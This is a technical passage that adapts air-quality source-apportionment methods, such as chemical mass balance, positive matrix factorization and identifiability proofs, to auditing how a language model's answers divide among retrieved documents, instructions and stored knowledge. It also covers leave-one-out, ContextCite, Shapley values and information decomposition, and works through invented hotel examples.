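In air, conservation of mass makes the linear mixing equation hold unless the particles react. No similar law requires sources' contributions to an answer's probability to add up, so an auditor must either show that a mixing equation fits the model's behaviour or adopt a rule, such as Shapley values, whose shares sum to the whole by definition. Using such a rule is legitimate, but because its shares always sum to 100%, the total is not evidence of how the sources combined.

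Some observations can rule out linear mixing. If the assistant answered "yes" with probability 0.95, w would be 0.75/0.70, or 1.07, and memory's weight would be −0.07. A weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers it averages, so if the profiles are right, these sources are not mixing linearly. Log-linear mixing also fails, because it would require a w of 1.21. A probability this high might arise if the document named the hotel's owner and the model had stored that owner's policy on dogs. The question alone would not elicit that policy, and the invented name might prevent the model from using the policy.

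Questions with more than two answers are a better test because the two equations can then make very different predictions. In this invented example, memory favours "no", the documents favour "yes", and both give some probability to a third answer.

| Answer | Memory | Documents | Linear mixture, w = 0.5 | Log-linear mixture, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.24 |
| Yes | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.405 | 0.24 |
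| Only small dogs | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

Multiplication penalises any answer that either source makes very unlikely, so the answer ranked second in both sources, "only small dogs", becomes the most probable. Linear mixing cannot make it the most probable at any weight with these profiles, because its probability stays at 0.19 while the larger of the probabilities for "yes" and "no" is at least 0.405.

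Instructions do not fit either equation as a third source. An instruction to reply with a single word makes every longer reply less likely, but it has no profile of its own because it favours neither "yes" nor "no". The auditor can keep the instructions the same in every run, including the no-context baseline. The weight then divides the answer between documents and memory under those instructions, and the auditor has to measure the effect of the instructions separately.

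### Testing the assumptions

In *Implementation of source apportionment using Positive Matrix Factorization*, Mooibroek, Hoogerbrugge and Bloemen (2007) defend the use of receptor models even though the models' basic assumptions never fully hold. Following Watson, they argue that an assumption is usually correct to some degree rather than simply true or false, and that the analyst has to measure how far it fails to hold. The table translates the six assumptions for a language model. The tests that follow adapt practice in air chemistry and are not an established audit procedure.

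| Assumption in chemical mass balance | What it requires of a language model |
|---|---|
| Each source's profile stays constant | Documents and memory each favour the same answers together as they do alone |
| Species do not react with each other | The output is a mixture of the profiles and contains nothing new |
| The analyst has included every significant source | The profiles cover everything that affects the answer |
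| There are no more sources than species | The question has enough distinct answers to determine every weight |
| Errors are random, uncorrelated and normally distributed | Repeated measurements scatter around the true probabilities without a shared bias |
| The profiles are linearly independent | Documents and memory favour measurably different answers |

The mixing model assumes that each source's profile stays constant, but a chimney's emissions change with the fuel and the operating conditions. Watson reports simulations in which researchers mixed known sources and then randomly altered the profiles. With four sources and 17 species, the fit recovered the amounts to within about 30% even when the profiles varied by 50%. The more the species outnumbered the sources, the less random errors mattered. A bias across a whole profile was more serious because it caused a proportionate error in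 that source's estimated amount.

The no-context baseline can be biased in this way. If the system prompt tells the assistant to cite a document and there are no documents, the model may decline to answer. The baseline then reflects the missing documents as well as what the model knows. An auditor can test for this by measuring the baseline with no documents, with irrelevant documents of similar length, and with the question reworded. If the probability of "yes" is 0.20 without documents and 0.30 with irrelevant ones, the linear weight falls from 0.71 to 0.67. The spread between the baselines gives a value for σ(f), the uncertainty of the profile. Measuring the documents' profile with several invented hotel names would give its uncertainty in the same way.

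A profile can also be wrong outside the setting where it was measured. Mooibroek and colleagues point out that an American profile for traffic may not apply in Eastern Europe. For the same reason, an auditor should measure every profile on the model version and with the system prompt under audit, and measure them again after either changes.

The hotel that costs 224 euros breaks the no-reaction assumption, since neither the document nor the instruction would produce that figure alone. A simple test is to check whether the observed probability of every possible answer lies between its two profile values. Under linear mixing it must, apart from measurement error.

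A stricter test changes the documents and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose the auditor writes two vaguer versions of the dog policy, which yield probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 for the invented hotel. Using the weights already estimated, linear mixing predicts 0.49 and 0.27 for the real hotel, while log-linear mixing predicts 0.43 and 0.26. The first version separates the two equations better. An auditor who cannot read the model's probabilities could ask the question 400 times and count the answers, which gives a standard error of 0.025, about half the gap between 0.49 and 0.43. If neither prediction holds, the documents' weight may depend on their wording, with a definite statement counting for more than a vague one.

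Air chemistry offers little guidance on how large a violation is tolerable here. When Watson wrote the protocol, researchers had not yet determined how much species could react before chemical mass balance became unreliable, and they usually assigned reactive species to compounds, as in the Fresno sample.

**All sources included.** In another simulation that Watson describes, four to eight sources contributed to the data, but the fit included only four. Omitting sources caused little error when the fit also excluded the species those sources mainly emitted. When the fit kept those species, it overestimated any included source that also emitted them. The warning signs were a calculated total well below the measured mass, and calculated concentrations of some species that were less than half or more than twice the measured values.

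The customer may have mentioned earlier in the conversation that a friend took a dog to this hotel. If the auditor leaves that turn out of the analysis, they will attribute its effect to the documents, because both favour "yes". The auditor can find out which earlier turns, tool outputs and other parts of the prompt matter by removing them one at a time. The auditor should also look for answers that have substantial probability in the full run but almost none in either profile, such as a reply that reports both the document's claim and the model's contrary belief.

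To check whether the method credits sources that contributed nothing, an auditor can add a decoy, the profile of a document that was never in the prompt. In the simulations, a source that had contributed nothing received a weight smaller than its standard error, provided its profile was distinct. If the decoy receives a large weight, the other weights are not reliable either.

Apportionment needs enough species to determine the source weights. If the profiles and the observations are complete probability distributions, the weights in a linear mixture must sum to one. With two sources, that leaves one unknown, and a yes-or-no question supplies one independent probability, which is enough to calculate w but not to check it. With a third source, that one probability can't determine the weights. For example, if the earlier conversation alone would give "yes" a probability of 0.60, the observed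 0.70 fits both a mix of 71% documents and 29% memory and a mix of 33% documents and 67% conversation.

Tokens are the species here, and a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them, but most have probabilities too small to help separate the sources. In air studies, too, the number of species measured is a poor guide to the number of sources an analyst can separate. Kleeman found that studies using metals, ions and simple carbon measurements could resolve three to six sources, while those that added detailed organic compounds could resolve eight or nine.

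Watson's protocol advises against entering both sulfur and sulfate in the same fit, because the duplicate would have too much influence. An auditor should likewise merge "yes" with "yes, it does" before fitting. The protocol's advice to fit samples separately also applies to language-model audits, since combining samples usually reduces the number of sources the method can resolve. Pooling many questions would supply more species, but it would also require assuming that each document has the same weight in every question.

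**Random errors.** Sampling error is easy to calculate for a language model. If the auditor asks a question 400 times and the true probability is 0.70, the standard error is 0.023. Repeating the question reduces this error but not others. Kleeman gives the example of a bias in a pump's airflow rate, which would shift every species on the filter together. The wording of a prompt can have a similar effect. If an auditor rewords the question ten ways and the results vary by 0.10 or more, wording is a larger source of error than sampling and belongs in the reported uncertainty.

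The probabilities of different answers are also correlated, because they sum to one. Overestimating "yes" means underestimating "no", so the two count as one measurement. Nor can the errors be normally distributed near 0 or 1, because a probability cannot go beyond those limits. Watson faces the same problem with concentrations, which cannot be negative, and suggests that the shape of the error distribution may not matter for errors below about 20% but probably does for large ones.

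### When the profiles look alike

Collinearity means that two source profiles are too similar for the fit to separate the sources. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.85 from memory and 0.90 from the documents, and the auditor observes 0.88 with an error of 0.02 either way. Linear mixing gives the documents a weight w of 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. Across the error range, from 0.86 to 0.90, w runs from 0.2 to 1.0, so the documents may have supplied anywhere from a fifth of the answer to all of it.

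Errors in the profiles widen the range further. For two sources that mix linearly, the standard error of the weight is approximately

σ_w = √(σ_p² + w² σ_context² + (1 − w)² σ_memory²) / |p_context − p_memory|

The expression under the root is the effective variance for this simple case. If all three probabilities have a standard error of 0.02, the weight of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.49. With the original profiles of 0.20 and 0.90, the same errors give the weight of 0.71 a standard error of only 0.04. The formula also shows when an impossible weight is convincing evidence. The weight of 1.07 is more than three standard errors above 1 if each probability is accurate to 0.01. If each is accurate only to 0.03, it is about one standard error above 1, and the excess could easily be noise.

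Profiles that are too similar to separate will be common in audits, because a good search step often retrieves documents that agree with what the model already knows. Whether two profiles are too similar also depends on the other sources in the sample, so an analyst has to check each sample separately. Watson cites a study in which diesel and petrol exhaust were distinguishable when they were the main sources of carbon in the air. When smoke from burning vegetation was also present, the researchers could estimate only a combined figure for motor vehicles.

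The combined figure is often still accurate. In tests with collinear profiles, the fit typically gave one source a large positive amount and the other a negative one, yet their sum came very close to the true total unless the profiles were nearly identical. *The Role of Receptor Models in Creating a Weight-of-Evidence Emission Reduction Strategy* (Watson and Chow, 2014) says that analysts must then give such sources a more general label. If the answer is the capital of Sweden, that label may be "documents or memory". This doesn't help a publisher who wants payment, but it does rule out the instructions and earlier conversation if the auditor has tested those.

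An early version of the US agency's software offered ridge regression, which reduces the instability by penalising extreme solutions. Henry showed that this was equivalent to altering the measured profiles until they were no longer collinear, and that the resulting amounts did not represent reality. Air-quality modellers abandoned the method. An auditor who stabilised a weight this way would also replace missing information with an assumption.

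Changing the sources themselves works better. Kleeman describes a study in which researchers released artificially enriched isotopes of the metal neodymium from a coal-fired power plant and collected particles downwind. The isotopes gave the plant a signature that no other source shared. Counterfactual substitution does much the same for a document by replacing a fact with a false variant that the model would be unlikely to produce from memory. An auditor can do this far more cheaply than researchers can release isotopes, but the result strictly applies only to the altered document.

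### Systems that mix by construction

Some language models do combine two complete distributions, so their designers know the mixing equation in advance. A nearest-neighbour language model has an ordinary model and a large store of text. For each position in that text, the store holds a vector, a list of numbers with which the model represents the preceding words, together with the token that came next. To continue a new text, the software finds the stored vectors closest to the current one and turns their next tokens into a probability distribution, in which closer neighbours count for more. It then interpolates:

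p = λ p_neighbours + (1 − λ) p_model

The developer chooses λ. Suppose it is 0.25, and the neighbours give "Stockholm" a probability of 0.80 while the model gives it 0.60. The neighbours contribute 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 and the model contributes 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. The total is 0.65, so the neighbours supplied 31% of the probability of "Stockholm". This differs from their overall weight of 25% for the same reason that traffic supplied a third of the particles but 83% of the lead.

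Even here, the equation holds only for individual tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens, λ is 0.5, and the neighbours give each token a probability of 0.9 while the model gives each 0.1. The mixture gives each token 0.5, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.25. Mixing the probabilities of whole answers would give half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01, or 0.41. An auditor who fitted a linear equation to whole answers from this system would wrongly conclude that the system did not mix linearly.

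The original RAG system of Lewis, Perez and colleagues was also a mixture, but across documents. It computed the answer's probability separately with each retrieved document and averaged the results, weighting each document by its relevance to the question. Each document's share of an answer is therefore well defined. The average does not separate documents from memory, however, because the network read each document using weights that also stored facts. Software can impose log-linear mixing too, by running a model with and without documents and adding the two sets of raw scores in fixed proportions.

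An ordinary assistant instead reads its instructions, documents and question as one sequence, using a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. At each layer, attention lets the representation of a token draw on those of earlier tokens, in proportions that depend on what all of them contain. Further steps transform the result nonlinearly, using the same weights that hold the model's stored knowledge. The network produces one set of raw scores and one distribution. It doesn't compute separate distributions for memory and the documents, so it has no λ for an auditor to recover.

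Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the network computes the raw scores from that total. This additive structure makes log-linear mixing a somewhat more natural first guess than linear mixing. But the terms in the sum are layer outputs, and each can depend on the documents, the instructions and the stored knowledge at once. A transformer may still behave like a mixture on a particular kind of question, and an auditor can establish that only by testing its outputs.

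## Estimating shares when the source profiles are unknown

The weights for the hotel question relied on an invented hotel name to approximate the documents' profile. Many questions have no such substitute. Air chemists have the same problem when nobody has measured what the local chimneys emit, and they often use positive matrix factorization (PMF), which estimates the profiles and the amounts together. But very different shares can fit the same data equally well.

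### How positive matrix factorization works

One filter is not enough for PMF. The analyst collects many samples at one site, often hundreds, in which the same sources appear in varying amounts. The model is the receptor balance with an extra index *n* for the sample:

x_ni = Σ_j s_nj f_ij + e_ni

The profile f_ij has no *n* because it is the same in every sample, and e_ni, the unexplained part, is called the residual. PMF solves for the profiles as well as the amounts, and requires both to be zero or positive. It looks for the values that minimise

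Q = Σ_n Σ_i (e_ni / σ_ni)²

where σ_ni is the uncertainty of that one measurement. Missing a lead value by 0.2 µg adds 4 to Q if its uncertainty is 0.1 µg, but only 0.25 if its uncertainty is 0.4 µg. Hopke advises doubling or tripling the uncertainty of any species that contains about as much noise as signal, because giving such a species even slightly too much weight does real harm, while giving it too little costs hardly anything.

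The original algorithm held the profiles fixed and solved for the amounts, then held the amounts fixed and solved for the profiles, repeating both steps until the solution converged. Later programs adjust both at once. The search can still stop at a local optimum, so analysts repeat it from several random starting points.

The analyst also has to choose the number of sources, or factors in PMF. Using too few factors merges real sources, and using too many splits one source into several. If the uncertainties are right, each measurement adds about 1 to Q, so a good fit has a Q close to the number of measurements. Adding more factors then barely lowers Q. Hopke also checks that the residuals are small and symmetric and that different starting points lead to the same solution, but concludes that no method identifies the correct number with certainty.

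PMF returns unnamed factors, which the user has to interpret using measured source profiles and emission inventories (EPA, 2014). Mooibroek and colleagues practised this on a year of simulated daily samples from an imaginary town, Palookaville, whose true sources they learned only afterwards. They settled on ten factors, one of which was rich in magnesium and matched no profile they had. Wind data placed it to the southwest, where the designers of the exercise had included a coal-burning source but left it off the map.

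The amounts were less reliable than the detective work. The predicted daily totals had a correlation of 0.993 with the measured ones, yet some of the individual sources were far off:

| Source | True average (µg/m³) | PMF estimate (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and roads | 28.9 | 25.6 |
| Area dust | 28.1 | 20.7 |
| Lime kiln | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Asphalt roofing | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| All ten factors | 68.7 | 67.7 |

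The simulation contained 16 sources, and the ten factors had to account for the mass of all 16. Mooibroek and colleagues attribute the overestimated shares of the small sources to this mismatch. An auditor who saw only the fit would have no indication that the lime kiln's share was four times too high.

Applying PMF to the travel assistant is an analogy. The samples could be 300 runs of the dog question, with the hotel's policy in one or several documents, near the start or end of the prompt. The species would be the possible answers. All the runs have to use the same question, because memory's profile for the dog question is unrelated to its profile for a question about capitals. The policy's wording also has to stay the same, or the documents' profile would change from run to run.

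### Different shares with the same perfect fit

Suppose one run gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the auditor knows neither source's profile. Each row of this table reproduces these probabilities exactly.

| Profile of the first source | Profile of the second source | Share of the first source |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 70% |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 75% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 83% |

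In the second row, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. When the profiles are less extreme, the first source must have a larger share to produce the same mixture. Statisticians call this lack of a unique solution rotational ambiguity. If the matrix G holds the amounts and F holds the profiles, then GF = (GT)(T⁻¹F) for any invertible matrix T, so the new amounts GT and the new profiles T⁻¹F fit exactly as well as the old ones.

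Requiring every number to be non-negative rules out some of these alternatives, but rarely all of them. More varied samples rule out others, because the profiles must be at least as extreme as the most extreme samples. If the probability of "yes" ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 300 runs, the first source's share of the run at 0.7 can be anywhere from 57% to 100%. If the probability ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, the first source's share of a run at 0.7 must be between 68% and 74%.

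Analysts narrow the choice further with outside knowledge. The FPEAK setting pushes the solution towards sharper profiles or more sharply varying amounts. Hopke reports that positive values, which sharpen the profiles, usually give more realistic results, but that there is no theoretical basis for choosing a particular value. In a study of Hong Kong's air, the fit put sulfate into almost every factor, which the researchers found implausible. When they forced the sulfate down in several factors, Q hardly rose, so the two solutions fit the data almost equally well. The EPA's software can measure some of this ambiguity. *Methods for estimating uncertainty in factor analytic solutions* (Paatero, Eberly and colleagues, 2014) describes three of its methods, which resample the data, displace values in the fitted factors, or do both.

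In *Identifiability-Aware Source Apportionment in City-Scale Advection-Diffusion Systems*, Bhardwaj and Subramanian (2026) tested what happens when an analyst relies on the fit alone. They simulated pollution reaching New Delhi's monitoring stations, including cases where the stations' readings could not distinguish two sources. In every such case, PMF, chemical mass balance and plain least squares gave separate shares without a warning. Bhardwaj and Subramanian's own method, which requires maps of the sources, checks how similar the sources' effects on the readings would be and recommends one combined share for sources that are too similar to separate.

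### When the shares are identifiable

Shares are identifiable if only one set of them is consistent with unlimited data. Jin, Spada and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Identification and Consistent Estimation of Source Apportionment*, prove this for one kind of share, the fraction of a species' average concentration that comes from each source. The road's 83% of the lead was a share of this kind, for a single sample. The proof needs four conditions besides linear mixing:

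- The number of sources is known.
- The source amounts follow a stable random process, so that a long record represents all of its behaviour. Regular daily or seasonal cycles are allowed.
- Each source is occasionally almost alone in a sample.
- No profile is a weighted combination of the others.

The third condition is the main reason the profiles can be recovered. If every sample is scaled so that its species sum to one, samples from three sources fill a triangle whose corners are the source profiles. Samples dominated by one source lie near a corner, so a long enough record reveals all three. Older proofs typically required a source to be completely alone at times, or to have its own chemical tracer. Jin and colleagues require only that samples come arbitrarily close to the corners as the record grows. Their algorithm picks the set of points that encloses the largest volume and treats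 those points as the profiles.

Jin and colleagues applied the method to 2,025 days of particles from a station on Greenland's ice sheet and chose six sources. Each source exceeded 80% of the scaled mixture on fewer than 1% of the days. This check is partly circular, since the percentages come from the fit itself. Nobody knows the true shares, and they prefer their result to PMF's partly because the groups of elements in their result make better chemical sense.

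An auditor can meet these conditions more easily than an air chemist because the auditor can design the samples. Runs without documents isolate the contribution of memory. Runs with an emphatic and repeated policy may come close to isolating the contribution of the documents, though the auditor cannot prove from any run that the documents act alone. Randomising the order of the runs and keeping the same model version would make the record stable. The fourth condition fails for Stockholm, where documents and memory favour the same answer. The instructions fail the third condition because they never produce an answer by themselves, so the auditor again has to hold them fixed.

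Linear mixing is still an assumption, but it can be tested. With two sources and three possible answers, linear mixing would put all the observed distributions on a straight line between the two profiles, so a curve rules it out. The proof also covers only measurement errors that scale a whole sample or a whole species. Counting answers from repeated runs produces a different kind of error. When Jin and colleagues simulated moderate errors of this kind, their estimates stayed inaccurate however much data they added. An auditor should therefore read the probabilities directly where the software allows it. Even then, the theorem guarantees only an average over many runs, and with measurement error, the amounts in any single run generally cannot be recovered.

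### Context Mixture Factorization

The closest counterpart to PMF for language models is Context Mixture Factorization (CMF), which Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Fast Training Dataset Attribution via In-Context Learning*. CMF divides a model's answers among datasets that may have been part of its training. Retrieved text serves only as a probe. For a yes-or-no question *q* asked without any documents, the method assumes that the probability of answer *y* is a linear mixture:

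p(y | q) = π₀ p₀(y | q) + Σ_k π_k p_k(y | q)

Here p_k is an imaginary model that specialises in dataset *k*, p₀ is an imaginary general-purpose model, and the weights π sum to one. The method then assumes that adding a passage c_k from dataset *k* has this effect:

p(y | q, c_k) = π₀ p₀(y | q) + (1 − π₀) p_k(y | q)

The passage transfers all the weight of the other datasets to dataset *k* and leaves the general model's weight unchanged. Fotouhi and colleagues concede that the mixture is "not fully realistic" and omits cases where a model combines data from several sources. For example, it could not represent a price of 224 euros calculated from two sources.

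With six datasets, each question needs seven runs, one without context and one for each dataset. A hundred questions then yield 700 observed probabilities, but the equations contain 700 unknown ones and six free weights. Adding questions never closes the gap. CMF therefore minimises a sum that includes two penalties, known as regularizers:

‖P − ΠP̃‖² − λ₁H(π) + λ₂‖P̃ − ½‖²

P holds the observed probabilities, P̃ those of the imaginary models, and Π the weights, arranged according to the two mixture equations. The first term measures the misfit. H is entropy, which is largest when all the weights are equal, so the second term favours equal weights. The third term pulls the imaginary models' probabilities towards one half. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

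The software starts with probabilities near one half and nearly equal weights. It holds the weights fixed and solves for the probabilities, keeping them between 0 and 1. Then it holds the probabilities fixed and solves for the weights, keeping them non-negative and summing to 1. It alternates between these two steps until the solution converges, as the original PMF algorithm does.

Fotouhi and colleagues tested four models, all now several generations old, on six datasets. One was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each with a relevant passage. The other five covered chemistry, natural science, history, biology and law.

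| Model | BoolQ weight | Base weight (π₀) | Accuracy without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

A reader might take the base weight for the share of memory and conclude that memory supplies 5% to 8% of an answer. But the first equation describes an answer given without documents, so the BoolQ weight is a part of memory too. In the first version of the paper, Fotouhi and colleagues define the base weight as the contribution of all other data sources. It doesn't track what the models know, either. Bloomz and Phi-3-mini have the same base weight, although one answered 43% of the questions correctly without context and the other 70%. (Guessing "yes" or "no" would get about half right, so accuracy is itself only a rough guide to memory.)

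The data do not determine the base weight in any case. Combining the two equations gives

p(y | q) = Σ_k [π_k / (1 − π₀)] p(y | q, c_k)

All the probabilities here are observable, and the weights enter only through the ratios π_k/(1 − π₀). Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 without context, 0.8 with a passage from dataset A and 0.4 with a passage from dataset B. The ratios must then be 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, but the base weight is not determined. It can be 0, with hypothetical models for A and B that answer "yes" with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. It can also be 0.5, with the general model at 0.7 and the models for A and B at 0.9 and 0.1. Both solutions reproduce all three observations. More questions can lower the largest possible base weight, but the penalties determine which value is chosen below that limit.

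Strong penalties make the estimated shares repeatable but do not ensure that they are accurate. In the first version's synthetic test, repeated runs from random starting points agreed only when the penalty constants exceeded 0.1. The test could not measure accuracy because it used random probabilities that were not generated from known shares. In the Greenland data, Jin and colleagues found that adding a penalty to an ordinary factorization changed the shares by far more than the uncertainty reported for either fit.

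The ratios are better supported, and Fotouhi and colleagues offer some evidence that they respond to training. They wrote questions about the 2024 Olympics, which none of the models had seen, and then trained the models on that material. The ratio for the Olympic dataset rose from 0.16 to 0.85 in Bloomz. Other results count against the method. FakeQ is an altered version of BoolQ that the models could not have trained on, yet it received weights of 0.42 to 0.48, about three quarters of BoolQ's. Fotouhi and colleagues attribute this to its resemblance to BoolQ, which suggests that the weights partly measure similarity. The published weights also don't always sum to one, as the method requires. GPT-4's sum to 1.11 for BoolQ, and those for the Olympic questions sum to about 0.5 in every model.

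The same paper's Shapley Context Method compares a model's answers with and without passages from a dataset, and averages the effect over combinations of datasets. It gives a high score to a dataset whose passages leave the answers unchanged, on the assumption that the model has already learned what they contain. But a model's answers would also stay the same if it ignored irrelevant passages, so the score cannot distinguish irrelevant passages from ones the model has already learned. The method gave BoolQ a score of 0.48 to 0.59 and took about six hours per model, compared with about an hour and a half for CMF.

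Factorization does not seem to have become common for language models. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) reviews context attribution methods that remove passages and measure the change, methods that use gradients, and approximations of removal that need less computation, but it covers no successor to CMF. Removal suits an auditor who controls the prompt, since it requires no profiles.

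## Removing sources and dividing the change

An auditor who controls the prompt can remove a source, run the prompt again and measure how much the output changes. Air-quality modellers do the same with simulated emissions and call it the brute-force method (Thunis et al.). Each removal gives only one impact, so to get shares that sum to the whole, the auditor has to make several removals and combine the results by a rule. The main methods differ in which removals they make and how they average the results.

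### Single deletions and a fitted model

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. The auditor deletes one source from the prompt and has the model compute the probability of its original answer from the shortened prompt. The source's score is the drop in that probability, usually measured in log-probability. The auditor then puts the source back and deletes the next one, so *n* sources need *n* + 1 runs.

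In these runs, the software feeds the original answer back into the model and records the probability of each token instead of generating new text. This keeps the wording fixed, but each probability also depends on the earlier part of the answer. After "The hotel has a heated", the word "pool" is likely even if the document that mentioned the pool has been removed. An auditor who scores only "pool" will therefore underestimate that document's effect.

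Leave-one-out becomes slow when the sources are sentences, because a long prompt has many of them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, proposed a method that needs fewer runs:

1. Split the retrieved text into sentences and delete a random selection of them, giving each sentence an even chance of staying.
2. Compute the probability of the original answer from what is left.
3. Convert that probability to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear equation better.
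4. Repeat with new random selections.
5. Fit a linear equation that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the equation is its score.

ContextCite fits its linear equation with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed 32 runs, compared with 99 for leave-one-out. Two sentences mattered, and removing both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of the drops from removing each alone, so the linear equation fitted well.

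Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test adds up the scores of the sentences kept in each new random selection and checks whether the sums fall in the same order as the answer's actual probabilities. They conclude that linear equations are often quite faithful. However, such an equation has no term for two sentences that affect the answer only in combination, and its weights need not sum to the probability the auditor wants to divide.

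### A three-source example

Suppose a customer asks the travel assistant to describe a hotel, and the auditor wants to apportion the answer's claim that the hotel has a pool among its sources. A retrieved document mentions the pool. The system prompt tells the assistant to list each hotel's facilities. The model may also have learned about the pool in training. The table gives made-up probabilities that the answer contains the claim, one for each combination of sources.

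| Sources present | Probability of the claim | Can the auditor run this case? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Documents | 0.6 | No |
| Instructions | 0 | No |
| Documents and instructions | 0.8 | No |
| Memory | 0.5 | Yes |
| Documents and memory | 0.7 | Yes |
| Instructions and memory | 0.6 | Yes |
| All three | 0.9 | Yes |

Leave-one-out compares the last row with the three rows that lack one source. The documents score 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, the instructions 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and memory 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. These scores total 0.6, so a third of the 0.9 is assigned to no source. Dividing each score by the total would give shares of 50%, 33% and 17%, but this would only hide the missing 0.3. It would also be impossible in the Stockholm case, where every score is zero.

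The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, instead starts with no sources and adds them one at a time. It credits each source with the change in the output's probability when that source is added. This change depends on the order in which sources are added, so the method averages it over all possible orders.

| Order of adding | Documents | Instructions | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
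| Documents, instructions, memory | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Documents, memory, instructions | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Instructions, documents, memory | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Instructions, memory, documents | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Memory, documents, instructions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Memory, instructions, documents | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.467 | 0.117 | 0.317 |

Every row sums to 0.9, so the averages do too. The shares are 52% for the documents, 13% for the instructions and 35% for memory. In general, with *n* sources and v(S) the value when only the set S is present, source *i* receives

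φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that excludes *i*, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before *i*.

Leave-one-out gives the instructions a larger share than memory (0.2 against 0.1), while Shapley reverses the order, with 0.117 for the instructions and 0.317 for memory. Leave-one-out tests memory only when the document is present to supply the same fact. Shapley also includes the orders in which memory comes before the documents, and in those orders it adds 0.5 or 0.6.

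*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* lists four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to the total value. Symmetry requires equal shares for sources that add the same amount to every combination. A source that never adds anything must get zero. Linearity requires the shares for two questions together to equal the sum of the shares for each, so that a platform can add up a publisher's earnings over a month. Leave-one-out satisfies every axiom except efficiency.

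The axioms are reasonable, but they do not determine what is fair. Symmetry, for example, gives a page and a copy of it the same payment, regardless of who wrote the original.

A more serious problem for this audit is that half of the table is hypothetical, because nobody can run the assistant with its memory switched off. Suppose the two memory-off values that include documents were 0.3 and 0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.8. The documents' share would fall from 52% to 35% and memory's would rise from 35% to 52%, yet nothing the auditor can observe would change.

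The auditor can avoid the hypothetical cases by dividing only the rise from 0.5 with memory alone to 0.9 with all three sources. Averaged over the two orders in which the documents and instructions can be added, the documents contribute 0.25 and the instructions 0.15. The first 0.5 remains as a baseline. Treating that baseline as memory's share would credit memory with 56% of the claim, but only because this rule always adds memory first.

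### Joint effects and the rule that splits them

Subtracting what the sources do separately from what they do together isolates their joint effects. In the hotel example:

| Term | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Documents alone | 0.6 − 0 | 0.6 |
| Instructions alone | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Memory alone | 0.5 − 0 | 0.5 |
| Documents with instructions | 0.8 − 0.6 − 0 | +0.2 |
| Documents with memory | 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.5 | −0.4 |
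| Instructions with memory | 0.6 − 0 − 0.5 | +0.1 |
| All three | 0.9 minus the terms above | −0.1 |

A positive joint term indicates synergy. The instruction to list facilities has no effect without a fact to list, but it makes the model more likely to use a fact it has. A negative term indicates redundancy, for example when the documents and memory both supply the fact about the pool.

The Shapley value divides each joint term equally among the sources in it. The documents get 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.033 = 0.467, as before. Equal division is a convention, and an auditor could instead split each term in proportion to what its sources achieve alone, on the grounds that a stronger source deserves more of a joint result. The documents would then get 59%, memory 41% and the instructions, which achieve nothing alone, 0%. Both rules use all eight probabilities and divide the same total of 0.9, so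 an audit should report the joint terms along with the shares.

The joint terms also depend on the scale. Documents and memory would add up to 1.1, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so some joint term had to be negative. If the two sources supplied the claim independently, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This is 0.3 less than the sum, which accounts for −0.3 of the −0.4.

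Partial information decomposition measures redundancy and synergy in bits. The information that source X carries about a target A by itself is its unique part plus the redundant part. The information that X adds once a second source Y is known is its unique part plus the synergistic part. So adding X to an empty prompt counts the redundancy but not the synergy, and deleting X from a full prompt does the reverse. With two sources, the Shapley value of X is its unique information plus half the redundancy and half the synergy.

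These identities leave one quantity free, so they do not determine the parts. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* fixes it by defining unique information over every joint distribution of A, X and Y that preserves the relation of X to A and of Y to A. X's unique information is the least information about A that X adds to Y in any of these distributions. Redundancy and synergy then follow by subtraction.

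A simpler measure, interaction information, is redundancy minus synergy, so the two can cancel out. In *Revisiting RAG Retrievers*, Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues (2026) used it to compare 13 search methods on four collections of questions that require combining several facts. Methods that search a graph of linked concepts were largely redundant with one another, while an older keyword method, BM25, complemented them.

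Neither measure applies to a single answer, because information in this sense is defined over many cases in which the sources and the target vary. On a related problem, identifying redundant steps in a model's written reasoning, the decomposition's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points above that of methods based on text similarity or information gain. Those tests did not cover dividing answers among documents, instructions and memory.

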